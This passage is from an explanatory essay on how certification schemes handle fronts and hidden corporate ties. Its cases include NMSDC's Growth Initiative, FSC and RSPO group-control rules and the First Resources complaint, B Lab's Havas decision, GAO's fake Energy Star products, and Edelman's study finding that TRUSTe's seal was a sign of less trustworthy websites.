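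The carmakers had a more direct interest. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler helped the council draft the proposal. Under a pilot program with the SBA, they could already count purchases from minority-managed firms with as little as 10 percent minority ownership.

Jorge Corralejo of the Latin Business Association called the proposal "a good setup to establish front organizations." Other opponents thought the firms no longer needed help, without disputing that they would be genuine. Harry Alford of the National Black Chamber of Commerce said that a company able to attract that kind of investment should leave the program. If a buyer could meet its goal with one large contract to a firm that was 75 percent white-owned, it would have less reason to look for small suppliers. The SBA's head, Aida Alvarez, first said she wanted private and public rules to be consistent. After meeting critics, she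 backed the 51 percent standard and said the council's plan ran counter to federal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SBA Chief Vows Support for 51% Minority Ownership Standard*.

The council did adopt the idea, as the Growth Initiative, though its starting date is unclear. Turke and Park (2022), in *Keys Facets Of Retooled Minority Biz Investment Program*, dated it to roughly the previous ten years, long after the debate. They explain that in a deal, the company splits each share into one voting and one nonvoting share, and the owner sells more nonvoting shares than voting ones. Suppose a founder splits 100 shares into 100 voting and 100 nonvoting shares, keeps 51 voting shares and sells the rest to a fund.

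| | Voting shares | Nonvoting shares | Share of votes | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 51 | 0 | 51% | 25.5% |
| Fund | 49 | 100 | 49% | 74.5% |

The founder barely meets both minimums, 51 percent of the votes and 25 percent of the equity. On this point the program became looser than the 1999 proposal its critics opposed, which would have barred investors from holding any voting stock.

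In other respects it is strict. Under NMSDC (2024), minority owners must be able to appoint most of the board, the chair must normally be a minority member with no ties to the investor, and most directors must be either independent or minority members with no such ties. The investor must also belong to an approved category. An investment fund, for example, needs at least $25 million under management, and its business must be investing in companies, not managing them. An ordinary American competitor that wants to trade through a minority firm would not qualify as an investor.

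The guidelines also test what the minority owners would receive in a sale. Suppose the fund in the table had negotiated the right to take back $20 million before anyone else was paid, and the company were now sold for $40 million. The founder would receive 25.5 percent of the remaining $20 million, or $5.1 million. That is under 13 percent of the price, so the company would fail the test even though its shareholdings had not changed.

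Some provisions weaken these safeguards. The council now counts all of an investment fund's stake as minority equity if it has certified the fund as minority-owned, up from 20 percent. A founder with 5 percent and a certified fund with 20 percent therefore reach the 25 percent minimum together. If the fund were only 51 percent minority-owned, the transport rules' method for parent companies, which would multiply the fund's stake by its minority-owned share, would give a total of about 15 percent. An investment subsidiary of one of the council's corporate members can also be an approved investor. The guidelines do not expressly stop a large buyer from owning most of a supplier this way and counting its purchases from that supplier toward its own goal.

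Investors also have reason to bargain over the certificate. Turke and Park suggest that investors may tie the founder's pay to it, hold back part of the purchase price until the firm renews it, or take greater powers if it lapses. Such terms encourage the founder to keep meeting the criteria, but they also penalize her for admitting that she no longer does.

Corralejo was right that a front would need a smaller stake under the new rule, but the conditions make the rule awkward for a front to use. A person who wants a figurehead can give her 51 percent of an ordinary small company and avoid the extra scrutiny of the board and the investor. NMSDC's *Growth Initiative* page lists only 16 certified companies, which fits the prediction that few firms would use the program. The list includes the broadcaster Urban One and two companies from the infrastructure contractor MasTec, which gives some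 support to the complaint that the benefit would go to companies that were already large.

### Canada's purchases from Indigenous firms

In 2021, Canada's federal government set a target of awarding at least 5 percent of the value of its contracts to Indigenous businesses. Indigenous Services Canada, a federal department, keeps a directory of eligible firms. Indigenous people must own and control at least 51 percent of each firm.

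A joint venture with a non-Indigenous company can also qualify if the Indigenous side owns and controls at least 51 percent. NMSDC, by contrast, does not certify joint ventures. On contracts reserved for Indigenous firms, Indigenous businesses must do at least 33 percent of the work by value, so the other partner can lawfully do up to $6.7 million of a $10 million contract. These rules let a small firm gain experience on jobs it could not handle alone, but they also give a large company a reason to look for a partner whose main contribution is its Indigenous status.

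Members of Parliament suspected that Dalian Enterprises, a small Indigenous-owned technology firm, had lent its status to Coradix Technology Consulting, a larger company without Indigenous owners. The two had won federal work as a joint venture, which came under scrutiny when parliamentary committees examined ArriveCAN, the government's expensive border app. Even if Coradix did most of the work, that would not by itself prove the allegation. In 2024 the government suspended both companies' security status, which shut them out of contracts that require clearance. The suspension was not a finding that they had broken the rules on Indigenous ownership or content.

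Indigenous organizations have argued that they, rather than a federal department, should decide which firms qualify. They have a strong case on identity. A First Nation knows its own members, so an applicant it vouches for doesn't have to prove ancestry to an official. People whom no community recognizes would still need another route, as they do with tribal enrollment in the United States. But a membership list doesn't show which partner in a joint venture did the work, so an Indigenous certifier would need the venture's invoices and payroll, just as the department does.

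## Sustainability labels and the uncertified parts of a corporate group

Keith Hedman and DISH wanted a certifier to believe that a tie existed, or at least that a small firm they backed was independent. A company that wants a sustainability label may instead need to deny a tie. Suppose a family owns ten palm oil plantations. It certifies the two that have never cleared any forest and sells their oil under the label. Everything on those two certificates is true, but the family clears forest on the other eight plantations through companies that it says belong to somebody else.

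Whether this counts as nominal compliance depends on the label's aim. If a label certifies only that a particular plank or barrel came from well-run land, the family has met both the criterion and the aim. But many buyers also want to avoid funding a business that destroys forests elsewhere, or improving its reputation. The main forestry and palm oil labels have both adopted this second aim, so they have had to define which companies count as part of the same business.

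### Six barred activities and eight signs of control

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose label appears on wood and paper, has a separate rule for the uncertified parts of a business. FSC's *Policy For Association* (2022) lists six activities that bar a company from holding a certificate or membership:

- illegal logging or illegal trade in forest products
- violating customary or human rights in the forest sector
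- violating workers' rights in the forest sector
- destroying forest areas of high conservation value
- converting natural forest
- using genetically modified trees, except for research

The company must keep its whole corporate group out of these activities, on both certified and uncertified land, but the rest of the group does not have to get certified. If FSC finds a violation, it can set conditions with deadlines or "disassociate", which means ending all its contracts with the company and its group. To return, a disassociated company must go through a remedy process, with requirements that an independent third party draws up.

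The policy dates from 2009. Its second version covered some indirect ties, but mainly those based on majority ownership or majority voting power, so a group could avoid it by keeping its stake in a logging company at 50 percent or below. The third version, in force since January 1, 2023, replaced that test with control. FSC took its definition from the Accountability Framework initiative's *Corporate group* (2022), part of a set of shared definitions for companies' supply-chain commitments. Control is the power to "direct, restrict, regulate, govern, or administer" another company's performance, through "authority, rights, contract, or other means". A stake above 50 percent counts as control unless there is evidence to the contrary, but one company can control another at any percentage of ownership.

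FSC considers eight factors when deciding whether one company controls another: formal ownership, public statements that the companies are a group, family ties, financial arrangements, shared managers, control of operations on the land, hidden owners, and shared resources such as an office. FSC's policy gives the example of a certified company that buys all of an uncertified supplier's timber and can veto its management plan. If the supplier cuts down natural forest, FSC would investigate whether the buyer controlled it, even though the two are separate companies.

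The eight factors have no thresholds, so applying them takes a lot of judgment. In October 2025, FSC's *Standard Operating Procedure to Determine Corporate Group Control* gave reviewers numbers to use. Some of the main ones are below.

| Tie between two companies | FSC may presume control if |
|---|---|
| Majority stake | One holds more than 50 percent of the other's shares or votes |
| Minority stake | The holder has a veto, or can appoint the chair or most of the board |
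| Shareholder's loan | The loan makes up 5 percent of the borrower's debt |
| Family | Close relatives of one company's shareholder, director or senior manager together hold more than 30 percent of the other |
| Managers | One person holds executive or full-time management posts in both |
| Outside directors | One third of the non-executive directors overlap |
| Sales | One was the other's only customer in any of the past three years |

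The treatment of vetoes is much stricter than the SBA's, which lets an investor in a veteran's firm block a sale or a merger without taking control. FSC also handles chains of ownership differently from the American transport program. In its example, Company A owns 80 percent of Company B, which owns 60 percent of Company C:

0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, or 48 percent.

That stake would be too small under the transport program's 51 percent rule, but FSC counts Company C as part of A's group, because A could have used its majority at B to stop C from logging. Each method suits its program's purpose, since the transport program is concerned with who receives the money and FSC with who could have prevented the damage.

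These presumptions stand unless the company rebuts them with company filings or contracts, or with a sworn declaration if it has no documents. FSC then decides. Putting the burden of proof on the company helps most with family businesses, where relatives seldom write down an agreement to act together and an outsider can hardly prove that one exists. But a group that has hidden a plantation company may also be willing to swear falsely that the company isn't its own. The review begins with the company's own map of the group, although FSC can check it against company registers, court records and commercial databases.

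FSC may presume that a company controls a supplier if it can impose environmental or social requirements on that supplier through a code of conduct. This presumption seems too broad, because a paper mill that orders its suppliers to protect forests would be at greater risk of being held responsible for their misconduct than a mill that requires nothing. The mill could rebut the presumption, and FSC describes its thresholds as indicators, not rigid rules. Even so, a cautious lawyer might advise the mill to drop its code.

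### Who belongs to a palm oil group

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) is a membership body of growers, traders, manufacturers, banks and campaign groups. In November 2019, it went from one definition of a group to six, to cover structures that the old definition missed. RSPO (2020) sets out the resulting membership rules. Three of them matter for hidden companies, and they do not fit together well.

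The first is compulsory. A parent company that controls other companies in the palm oil business must join on behalf of all of them. The definition of control is wide, covering influence through shares, contracts or operations, and even a company that is merely accustomed to following the parent's wishes, under an obligation "whether formal or informal". But the parent must itself be a company or other organization, so a person who owns two plantation companies directly does not count as a parent.

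The second provision lets such people register several companies as one group if they own more than half of each. The third appears to remove that choice. Companies that the same beneficial owner owns or controls "shall be deemed to be part of a Group". A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the share register. For this purpose, the rules treat a stake of 25 percent or more as a controlling interest, and they mention family links as another way to exercise control.

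The parent declares to RSPO which companies belong to its group, and RSPO may ask for accounts or legal documents to confirm the list. RSPO's *Disclosure of Corporate Ownership Structure* (2025) requires a parent that wants to add a subsidiary to supply an annual report or shareholder records showing that it owns the company. This stops a group from adding a plantation it doesn't own, but it doesn't expose companies the group hides, because the requirement doesn't apply to a company the parent never mentions.

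### First Resources and the alleged shadow companies

First Resources, a palm oil producer listed in Singapore, joined RSPO in 2008 and pledged in 2015 to stop clearing forest. Members of Indonesia's Fangiono family own most of the company. In 2021 a group of NGOs complained to RSPO that First Resources secretly controlled other producers that were still clearing forest. Campaigners call these shadow companies. RSPO's decision refers to them by letter. Mongabay's *RSPO sparks NGO outrage for dismissing complaint over alleged shadow companies* (2025) reports that the NGOs believe they are FAP Agri, Ciliandry Anky Abadi (CAA) and New Borneo Agri (also known as the Sulaidy group).

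Much of the published evidence comes from *Chasing Shadows*, a 2023 investigation by The Gecko Project that built on earlier Greenpeace research. CAA shared an office address with First Resources' main Indonesian subsidiary for eight years. FAP Agri had also used First Resources' address, and the Sulaidy group's holding company was registered on the same floor of a Jakarta tower as First Resources' offices. The same two men were directors, commissioners or executives in all three groups. Both had also worked for companies connected with Martias, the family's father and the founder of First Resources.

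Ownership records linked CAA and FAP Agri to the family of First Resources' chief executive, Ciliandra Fangiono. Greenpeace identified CAA's owners as Martias's second wife and two of their children, who are Ciliandra's half-siblings. An offshore company hid FAP Agri's majority owner until a share listing in 2020 revealed that the main shareholder was Ciliandra's sister Wirastuty, who also had a large stake in First Resources. The records showed no such link for the Sulaidy group. An Indonesian man named Sulaidy held most of its shares until 2017, when they passed to an owner in a secrecy jurisdiction.

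Shared addresses and family ties are weak evidence of common control by themselves. Testimony from former staff is stronger because it concerns who gave the orders. The Gecko Project interviewed 14 people who had worked for First Resources or the alleged shadow companies between 2011 and 2022. Six had trained at First Resources' center in Sumatra and then been posted to FAP Agri or New Borneo Agri. When one of them asked why he was not working for First Resources, his manager told him FAP Agri was part of it. Others described a single office that analyzed data from both the "sustainable" company and those clearing forest. Reporters chose these witnesses, and the manager, speaking casually, may have been wrong about how the companies were legally related. But documents also named First Resources employees as legal representatives of the Sulaidy companies, which is hard to explain if the two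 businesses were unrelated.

An Indonesian court had accepted evidence of this kind before. At Martias's corruption trial in 2007, a law professor testified that a group without a holding company was "just a fiction". A forestry official conceded that it was very difficult to prove legally that the companies were one group, but concluded that they must be because they shared an office and representatives. The court found that Martias controlled them and convicted him.

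First Resources denied controlling any of the three groups. It said CAA and the Sulaidy companies were not its subsidiaries, associates or related parties, and that FAP Agri was a supplier under separate management. It told RSPO that FAP Agri was an "ad-hoc supplier". Yet its 2023 annual report listed about $100 million of transactions with FAP Agri, roughly 10 percent of its sales, in a category that the Singapore exchange reserves for related parties. The company told Mongabay that the exchange's category was a technical matter and that "ad-hoc" meant the trade was irregular.

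RSPO hired an independent investigator, and its complaints panel ruled in August 2025 that First Resources had not broken the membership rules. The complaints of deforestation and abuse also failed, because they depended on proving control. But the panel suspended the company for three months for playing down its trade with FAP Agri. The table compares the panel's reasoning on each group with what FSC could presume from the same alleged facts, assuming the NGOs' identifications are correct.

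| Alleged shadow company | RSPO panel's reasoning | FSC's likely starting point |
|---|---|---|
| FAP Agri | Shares a beneficial owner with First Resources, but is not an RSPO member | Control, if the chief executive's sister holds more than 30 percent |
| CAA | Family ties exist, but the relatives are legally distinct people | Control, if half-siblings count as siblings and hold more than 30 percent |
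| New Borneo Agri | Secrecy laws hid the owner, so there was not enough evidence of control | Unclear, unless the same person held management posts in both companies |

RSPO defended the ruling on FAP Agri by saying that it could not suspend a non-member. The NGOs answered that they wanted it to punish First Resources, which was a member, for failing to declare FAP Agri. RSPO had the power to do that, but its rules partly support each side. The clause that treats companies with the same beneficial owner as a group makes no exception for non-members. However, a later implementing clause refers to companies in a group membership, with separate memberships or in other membership categories, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of members. The compulsory rule for parent companies also did not clearly apply, because a person, not a company, linked FAP Agri to First Resources.

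The reasoning on New Borneo Agri is more troubling because it favours groups that hide their ownership thoroughly. The panel could not see who owned the company, so it gave First Resources the benefit of the doubt. The NGOs wanted RSPO to make companies prove that they do not control a linked business, much as FSC now does.

An appeals panel upheld the decision on December 9, 2025. Forest Peoples Programme, an NGO that has documented land conflicts at FAP Agri, argues in *Why the RSPO's Latest Appeals Decision Puts the Entire RSPO System at Risk* that the panel left the beneficial-owner clause with no effect. According to the NGO, the panel found that shared owners, common operating manuals and economic dependence together did not amount to control. If that account is right, the panel read a broadly worded definition narrowly, since common manuals and economic dependence are the kind of informal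 influence the definition mentions.

First Resources treated the outcome as vindication. MT Newswires' *RSPO Upholds Decision Clearing First Resources from Breach of Rules* (2025) reports that the company called the suspension an administrative sanction unrelated to its environmental practices and said it remained a member throughout. Some customers, including BASF, Procter & Gamble and Danone, had applied a stricter test and, after the 2023 investigation, stopped buying from First Resources or asked their suppliers to stop. Its mills still appeared in lists that PepsiCo published for 2024 and General Mills for 2025.

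An earlier complaint of this sort also failed. In 2018 two campaign groups alleged that RSPO members had not declared plantation companies in Papua. According to EIA UK's *Palm oil watchdog takes five years to address and dismiss deforestation complaint*, RSPO took five years to dismiss the case for lack of evidence. Any forest clearing could have continued during that time.

RSPO has acknowledged that its rules do not fully cover members whose owners also own non-members. A revision was due to go to its board in September 2025, but Forest Peoples Programme was still asking for clearer rules the following February. First Resources also faces a different accusation. The Straits Times' *Two S’pore-listed palm oil firms named in Greenpeace report* describes fires that Greenpeace detected in August and September 2026 on several plantations, one of them run by a subsidiary that First Resources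 bought in 2025. The company says that hotspots near its land don't show who started a fire. Satellite images and ground inspections can help settle where the fires began without anyone first having to establish who owns the company involved.

### Eighty points out of 200

B Corp certification covers a whole business instead of a crop or a forest. B Lab, the nonprofit that runs it, certifies companies in any industry for their treatment of workers, communities and the environment. Until recently, a company filled in a questionnaire, the B Impact Assessment, and sent documents for B Lab to evaluate. Just Food reports that a company needed at least 80 points out of 200. The points came from five areas, and A&L Goodbody's *Evolving B Corp certification* notes that none had a minimum score.

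The scores below are invented. They show how a company could ignore one area and still pass, while a more even company failed.

| Area | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 18 | 14 |
| Workers | 30 | 17 |
| Community | 27 | 16 |
| Environment | 3 | 17 |
| Customers | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 84 | 79 |
| Result at 80 points | Certified | Refused |

Under B Corp's points system, a polluter with generous pensions could be certified without lying to anyone. B Lab would see its weak environmental score, but a shopper who assumes that a B Corp is at least decent on the environment would see only the label. The Grocer called the points system one of B Corp's biggest weaknesses for this reason. South Africa's scorecard similarly lets a company make up for having few black managers by transferring shares.

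B Lab published new standards in 2025 that drop the total score. A company must now meet requirements in each of seven topics: purpose and stakeholder governance, climate action, human rights, fair work, environmental stewardship, justice and inclusion, and government affairs. If the old standards had required at least 6 points in each area, Company X would have failed on the environment, however well it treated its workers, and Company Y would have passed in every area. The new standards set specific requirements instead of points, and a third party has to verify that the company meets them.

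Minimums also have drawbacks. Company X gets no credit for scoring 13 points higher than Company Y on workers, so it has less reason to stay that far ahead. A company that does outstanding work in six topics but falls just short in the seventh gets the same result as one that fails all seven, unless it can fix the shortfall. A company might also meet any of the requirements only on paper. A human rights policy is easy to write, and the verifier has to find out whether anyone follows it.

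The change is gradual. Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes* says that companies due for renewal by the end of 2025 could still use the points system if they submitted their assessment by June 30, 2025, and that companies due in 2026 got an extra year to prepare for the new standards. All new submissions now use the new standards, according to B Lab UK's *The new B Lab Standards (V2)*. But certificates normally last three years, so until 2028 some companies may still carry a label they earned under the points system.

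### Four Havas agencies and one oil company

Minimum requirements stop a company from offsetting bad conduct in one area with good conduct in another, but only within the company that B Lab assesses. If a group has a subsidiary certified on its own, B Lab does not assess the conduct of the other subsidiaries. Company X could move its factory into a sister company and raise its environmental score without reducing any pollution.

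B Lab had to decide how far to look beyond the applicant after Havas, a French advertising group, won the oil company Shell's media account in September 2023. Four Havas agencies (London, New York, Lemz and Immerse) were B Corps. Clean Creatives, which campaigns against advertising for fossil fuel companies, filed a complaint with more than two dozen B Corp agencies from outside Havas. Havas's chief executive, Yannick Bolloré, replied that working with Shell would help influence Shell's sustainability, according to BestMediaInfo's *Havas loses B Corp certification over ties with Shell*.

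In July 2024, B Lab ended the certification of four Havas agencies over the group's work for Shell, although none of the four had worked for Shell, and declared the rest of the group ineligible. *Havas agencies B Corp certification revoked over work with Shell* (Buaya, 2024) quotes B Lab as saying that, because of Havas's structure and the brand name some of its agencies shared, "the entire group is ultimately required to earn certification." B Lab offered suspension and remedial action as a way to stay in the scheme, but DeSmog's *Havas Agencies Lose B Corp Status Over Work For Shell* (2024) reports that Havas declined.

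The shared name is a reasonable ground for requiring the whole group to earn certification, because a client who sees that Havas London is a B Corp will probably think well of all of Havas, including the office that works for Shell. Still, the four agencies already had the same name and parent when B Lab certified them. If that was the requirement, B Lab let the group benefit from the label first and enforced the rule only after a complaint about a particular client.

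A multinational can also easily satisfy a test that relies on a common brand. It can buy a well-liked small company, keep its old name, and let it hold the certificate. Large food companies own many brands that shoppers don't connect with one another. Evian, for example, is a certified brand owned by Danone. The Grocer mentions a court case that Danone brought over French plastic laws among the controversies that B Lab wanted to answer with its new standards. Most people who buy Evian would not know about the case, or that Danone was involved.

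B Lab denies that it lowered its standards to make room for multinationals. Its *FAQs* on the new standards say that larger companies face more requirements, harder ones, and closer verification. B Lab also has a reason to want multinationals, because if it aims to change how most people's employers behave, it can't do so with small firms alone. B Lab UK's *B Lab publishes new B Corp standards, raising the bar for businesses* counts almost 10,000 certified companies with nearly a million workers, or about 100 per company. One multinational could add more workers than several hundred B Corps of that size.

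Stricter requirements for large companies help only if B Lab assesses the right company. A subsidiary with 200 employees would face very different requirements if its parent, with 90,000, counted as the applicant. Applying the Havas reasoning to every group would close that gap, but it would exclude many subsidiaries that have no say in what their parents do.

### The cost to clean units

A group-wide test can be unfair to subsidiaries. Staff at the four Havas agencies had met B Lab's criteria, but the agencies lost the label because of a contract that another part of the group had signed. A subsidiary's managers usually can't overrule its parent, so the threat of losing the label pressures people who can respond only by persuading the parent.

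Companies may also leave a certification scheme. In November 2023, community representatives complained to RSPO about PT Grahadura Leidong Prima, a subsidiary of Bakrie Sumatera Plantations, over plantations it had promised to develop for local people. Palm Oil Magazine's *RSPO Terminates PT Bakrie Sumatera Plantations Tbk Membership Over Ethical Violations* (2024) reports that the parent withdrew from RSPO in August 2024, during the investigation, although its headline describes this as a termination by RSPO. Either way, RSPO lost most of its influence over a dispute it had been trying to resolve. The timing alone doesn't prove that the complaint caused the parent to leave, let alone that a broader definition of a group would make more companies leave.

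Whether a group leaves the scheme or cleans up depends on how much the label is worth to it. Suppose certification earns a group $2 million a year, and clearing forest through an uncertified company earns it $1 million. Under a test that covers only the certified unit, the group earns both amounts. Under a group-wide test it has to choose, and it earns more by keeping the label and not clearing. If clearing forest earns $10 million instead, the group will give up the label and keep clearing. The scheme then no longer endorses the group's business, but the forest is no better off, and the clean unit may let its standards slip once it has no certificate to protect.

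FSC gives that last point as its main reason for covering whole groups. It doesn't want its name associated with the destruction of forests, because a label that buyers no longer trust is worth little to the companies that earned it honestly. Forest Peoples Programme's *Civil society organisations call for reform of RSPO membership rules* makes the same case to RSPO. It warns that RSPO is exposed to charges of greenwashing when a group gets certificates for the plantations it admits to owning while its shadow companies carry on as before.

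FSC also answers part of the fairness objection by asking less of the uncertified companies than B Lab asked of Havas. They only have to stay out of six seriously harmful activities, not earn a certificate, so a clean sawmill can keep its label even if its sister companies are mediocre. When FSC finds a violation, it can let the group stay on conditions, and an expelled group can come back by repairing the damage. This makes the test easier to defend when it is applied to a parent that could have stopped the damage. It is harder on a sawmill whose sister company belongs to the owner's estranged brother, because the sawmill would have to prove that the two of them don't work together.

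## Energy Star and TRUSTe, two labels granted on the applicant's word

In 2009, a manufacturer could get the Energy Star label for most kinds of product by reporting good numbers, so it seldom needed a front or a hidden sister company. Energy Star is the U.S. government's label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992, and the Department of Energy (DOE) began helping to run it in 1996. Labeled products were generally 10 to 25 percent more efficient than the federal minimum. Federal agencies had to buy labeled products or ones from a similar DOE list, homeowners could claim tax credits on some of them, and states were preparing to give nearly $300 million in rebates.

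### A gasoline-powered alarm clock

To test Energy Star, investigators from the Government Accountability Office invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a cell phone (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). Energy Star accepted all four as partners within two weeks without calling or visiting them, and let them download its logos before any of their products had been approved. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products with efficiency figures that met the criteria. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

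One of the 15 approved products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. Its model name was Black Gold, and its description called it "surprisingly quiet." An automated system handled the submission and flagged only unusual figures. The clock's figures were plausible, so EPA officials thought it likely that nobody had read the description. Energy Star also approved a room air cleaner that appeared on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

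Energy Star also accepted implausible figures. The investigators claimed their dehumidifier was 20 percent more efficient than the best one on Energy Star's list. Energy Star asked them to confirm the number, they did so by email, and the dehumidifier got its label.

Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products.

| Independent verification | Products | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
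|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Not required | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

Officials rejected two of the four products after looking for laboratory evidence, but took the word of GAO's firm on another. Four products are too few to give a success rate. The firm claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute, an industry laboratory, had tested its fan. Officials checked with the institute, learned that it had not, and rejected the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that had no results from an accredited laboratory. For the air cleaner, the firm left out the file number of a required safety test. Officials asked the firm whether the product met the standard, and accepted an email saying that it did.

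An EPA official said the fake certifications had not hurt consumers because the products did not exist, according to the building website Green Building Advisor. But a manufacturer could have submitted the same figures for a real refrigerator, and two of the invented firms received purchase inquiries from real companies because Energy Star listed them as partners.

EPA's better argument was that it also checked products already in stores, and GAO did not test those checks. Manufacturers also tested each other's products. After competitors complained about LG, DOE eventually ordered the company to remove the label from some of its refrigerators. Haier agreed to repair freezers in customers' homes after finding that a defective part might have made four models use more energy than it had reported. In both cases customers had already bought the products, and EPA retested only high-volume products.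 GAO's experiment shows how easily a product could get the label on a false claim, but not how many manufacturers made false claims.

### Laboratory tests from 2011

In September 2009, before GAO published its results, EPA and DOE agreed to require laboratory tests. The new procedure took effect on January 1, 2011, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). Under it, a manufacturer may use the label only after an EPA-recognized laboratory has tested the product and an EPA-recognized certification body has reviewed the data. Energy Star's *Third-Party Certification* sets out the same rule today.

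The certification body must also retest some products every year. Intertek's *ENERGY STAR®*, a certifier's guide for its clients, puts the share at 10 percent of each manufacturer's products, chosen at random. DOE (2013) planned further tests of its own. The 2009 agreement called for testers to take products off store shelves, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to supply a specially prepared unit.

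The first test is not always independent. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* says a manufacturer can use its own unaccredited laboratory if it joins a program in which the tests are witnessed or supervised. This saves money, and some of the manufacturers GAO interviewed were considering participating less because of the cost. The interviews were not a representative sample, but cost can also keep a manufacturer of efficient products from getting a label.

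Laboratory tests also can't correct a criterion that measures the wrong thing. GAO had reported in 2007 that some products qualified based on their energy use in standby mode rather than while working. Consumer Reports and DOE's inspector general had found that manufacturers could use an appliance's computer controls to manipulate test results. A refrigerator programmed to detect the test could pass honestly run tests and still use more electricity in a kitchen, so a third party would be confirming nominal compliance.

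Good evidence on how the 2011 reform changed compliance is hard to find. EPA had received about 10,000 new product submissions by May 2011, so manufacturers did not abandon the label, but that count doesn't measure the products' efficiency. It would be better to compare the share of labeled products bought from stores that failed testing before and after the reform.

The program nearly ended in 2025, when EPA drafted plans to eliminate it. More than 1,000 manufacturers, builders, local governments and advocacy groups had asked the administration to keep it, and early in 2026 Congress gave it about $33 million. KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026) quotes a green-building lobbyist who said staff losses had slowed the certification of new products. On March 3, EPA and DOE agreed to make DOE the lead agency, and EPA expects the move to be complete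 by July 2027 (*ENERGY STAR*). The agreement (DOE, 2026) allows EPA to transfer funds to DOE but doesn't require it to. Private certifiers now do most of the checking, but the government still needs staff to decide which certifiers to recognize and which products to disqualify.

Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told KIOS that if the government stopped running Energy Star, a private company would provide the information if people found it useful. She cited Consumer Reports, which gets much of its money from readers. A private certifier can also get its money from the companies it certifies, as TRUSTe did.

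### Certified websites that were worse than average

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on registration and checkout pages. Microsoft and eBay used it. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed such private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. To get the seal, a website assessed its own practices, disclosed what data it collected and how it used that data, agreed to a complaints process, and paid up to $7,999 a year.

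*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) compares the members of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine, with about half a million of the most popular websites. Edelman judged trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested websites. The software gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed sites' programs on virtual computers, scanned them for spyware, and looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

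| Websites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also remained statistically significant when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He made that comparison because TRUSTe's members may have run more complicated sites, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

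BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, had about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices. It accepted only members of a local bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its much better result rests on small numbers, with three bad sites where the average rate would have given about seven. The difference was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions, and among sites with forms or downloads his estimate had the opposite sign. The evidence that TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that BBBOnLine's was a good one.

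TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. It said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its program, and that a database error had put a third on its list. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and he acknowledged that SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. The privacy policy of one member, Maxmoolah.com, allowed it to share users' addresses, and a tester who gave the site an address received 485 emails in a week.

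That objection is fair to TRUSTe but doesn't help visitors much. If Maxmoolah followed its published policy, it may have met the disclosure criterion, but visitors who saw the seal would have assumed the site was safe to sign up with.

### Why a cheap label attracts the wrong applicants

Economists call it adverse selection when the people most eager to accept an offer are those the other side least wants to deal with. The usual example is insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to make claims. Edelman applied the idea to certification.

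Visitors can't tell honest websites from dishonest ones, and they take a seal as a good sign. A famous, honest site gains little from a seal because people already trust it. An obscure site that makes money by selling email addresses may gain a lot, since it can sell the address of every hesitant visitor who signs up. A demanding certifier would offset this advantage by requiring sites to stop selling addresses, which would cost the dishonest site most of its income and an honest site nothing. But a questionnaire takes either site only an afternoon to fill in, so the dishonest site, which has more to gain, is more likely to apply.

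Suppose there are 900 honest websites and 100 dishonest ones, and that 10 percent of the honest sites and 30 percent of the dishonest ones apply for a seal.

| Group | Honest | Dishonest | Share dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All websites | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Seal holders, no checks | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| Seal holders, checks catch two thirds of dishonest applicants | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Seal holders, checks catch 80 percent of them | 90 | 6 | 6% |

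Without checks, a visitor would be safer choosing a site at random. Checks that catch two thirds of the dishonest applicants only make the seal worthless instead of harmful. In general, a seal is good news about a site only if honest sites are more likely to hold it than dishonest ones:

P(seal | honest) > P(seal | dishonest).

TRUSTe did not meet this condition. In Edelman's data, about 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites had its seal, compared with 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe would have had to reject at least 28 of its 50 untrustworthy members for the seal to be even weak evidence that a site was trustworthy.

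Visitors should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, and websites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggested that this may take years if visitors learn slowly, because the certifier's early members give it a good name that later ones can exploit. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy. The untrustworthy share was 1.8 percent of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. The 5.4 percent above covers only members that were among the most popular sites. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he applied recent ones to the old membership lists, and a site that became untrustworthy in 2005 was also counted as untrustworthy in 2000.

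### Paying the certifier

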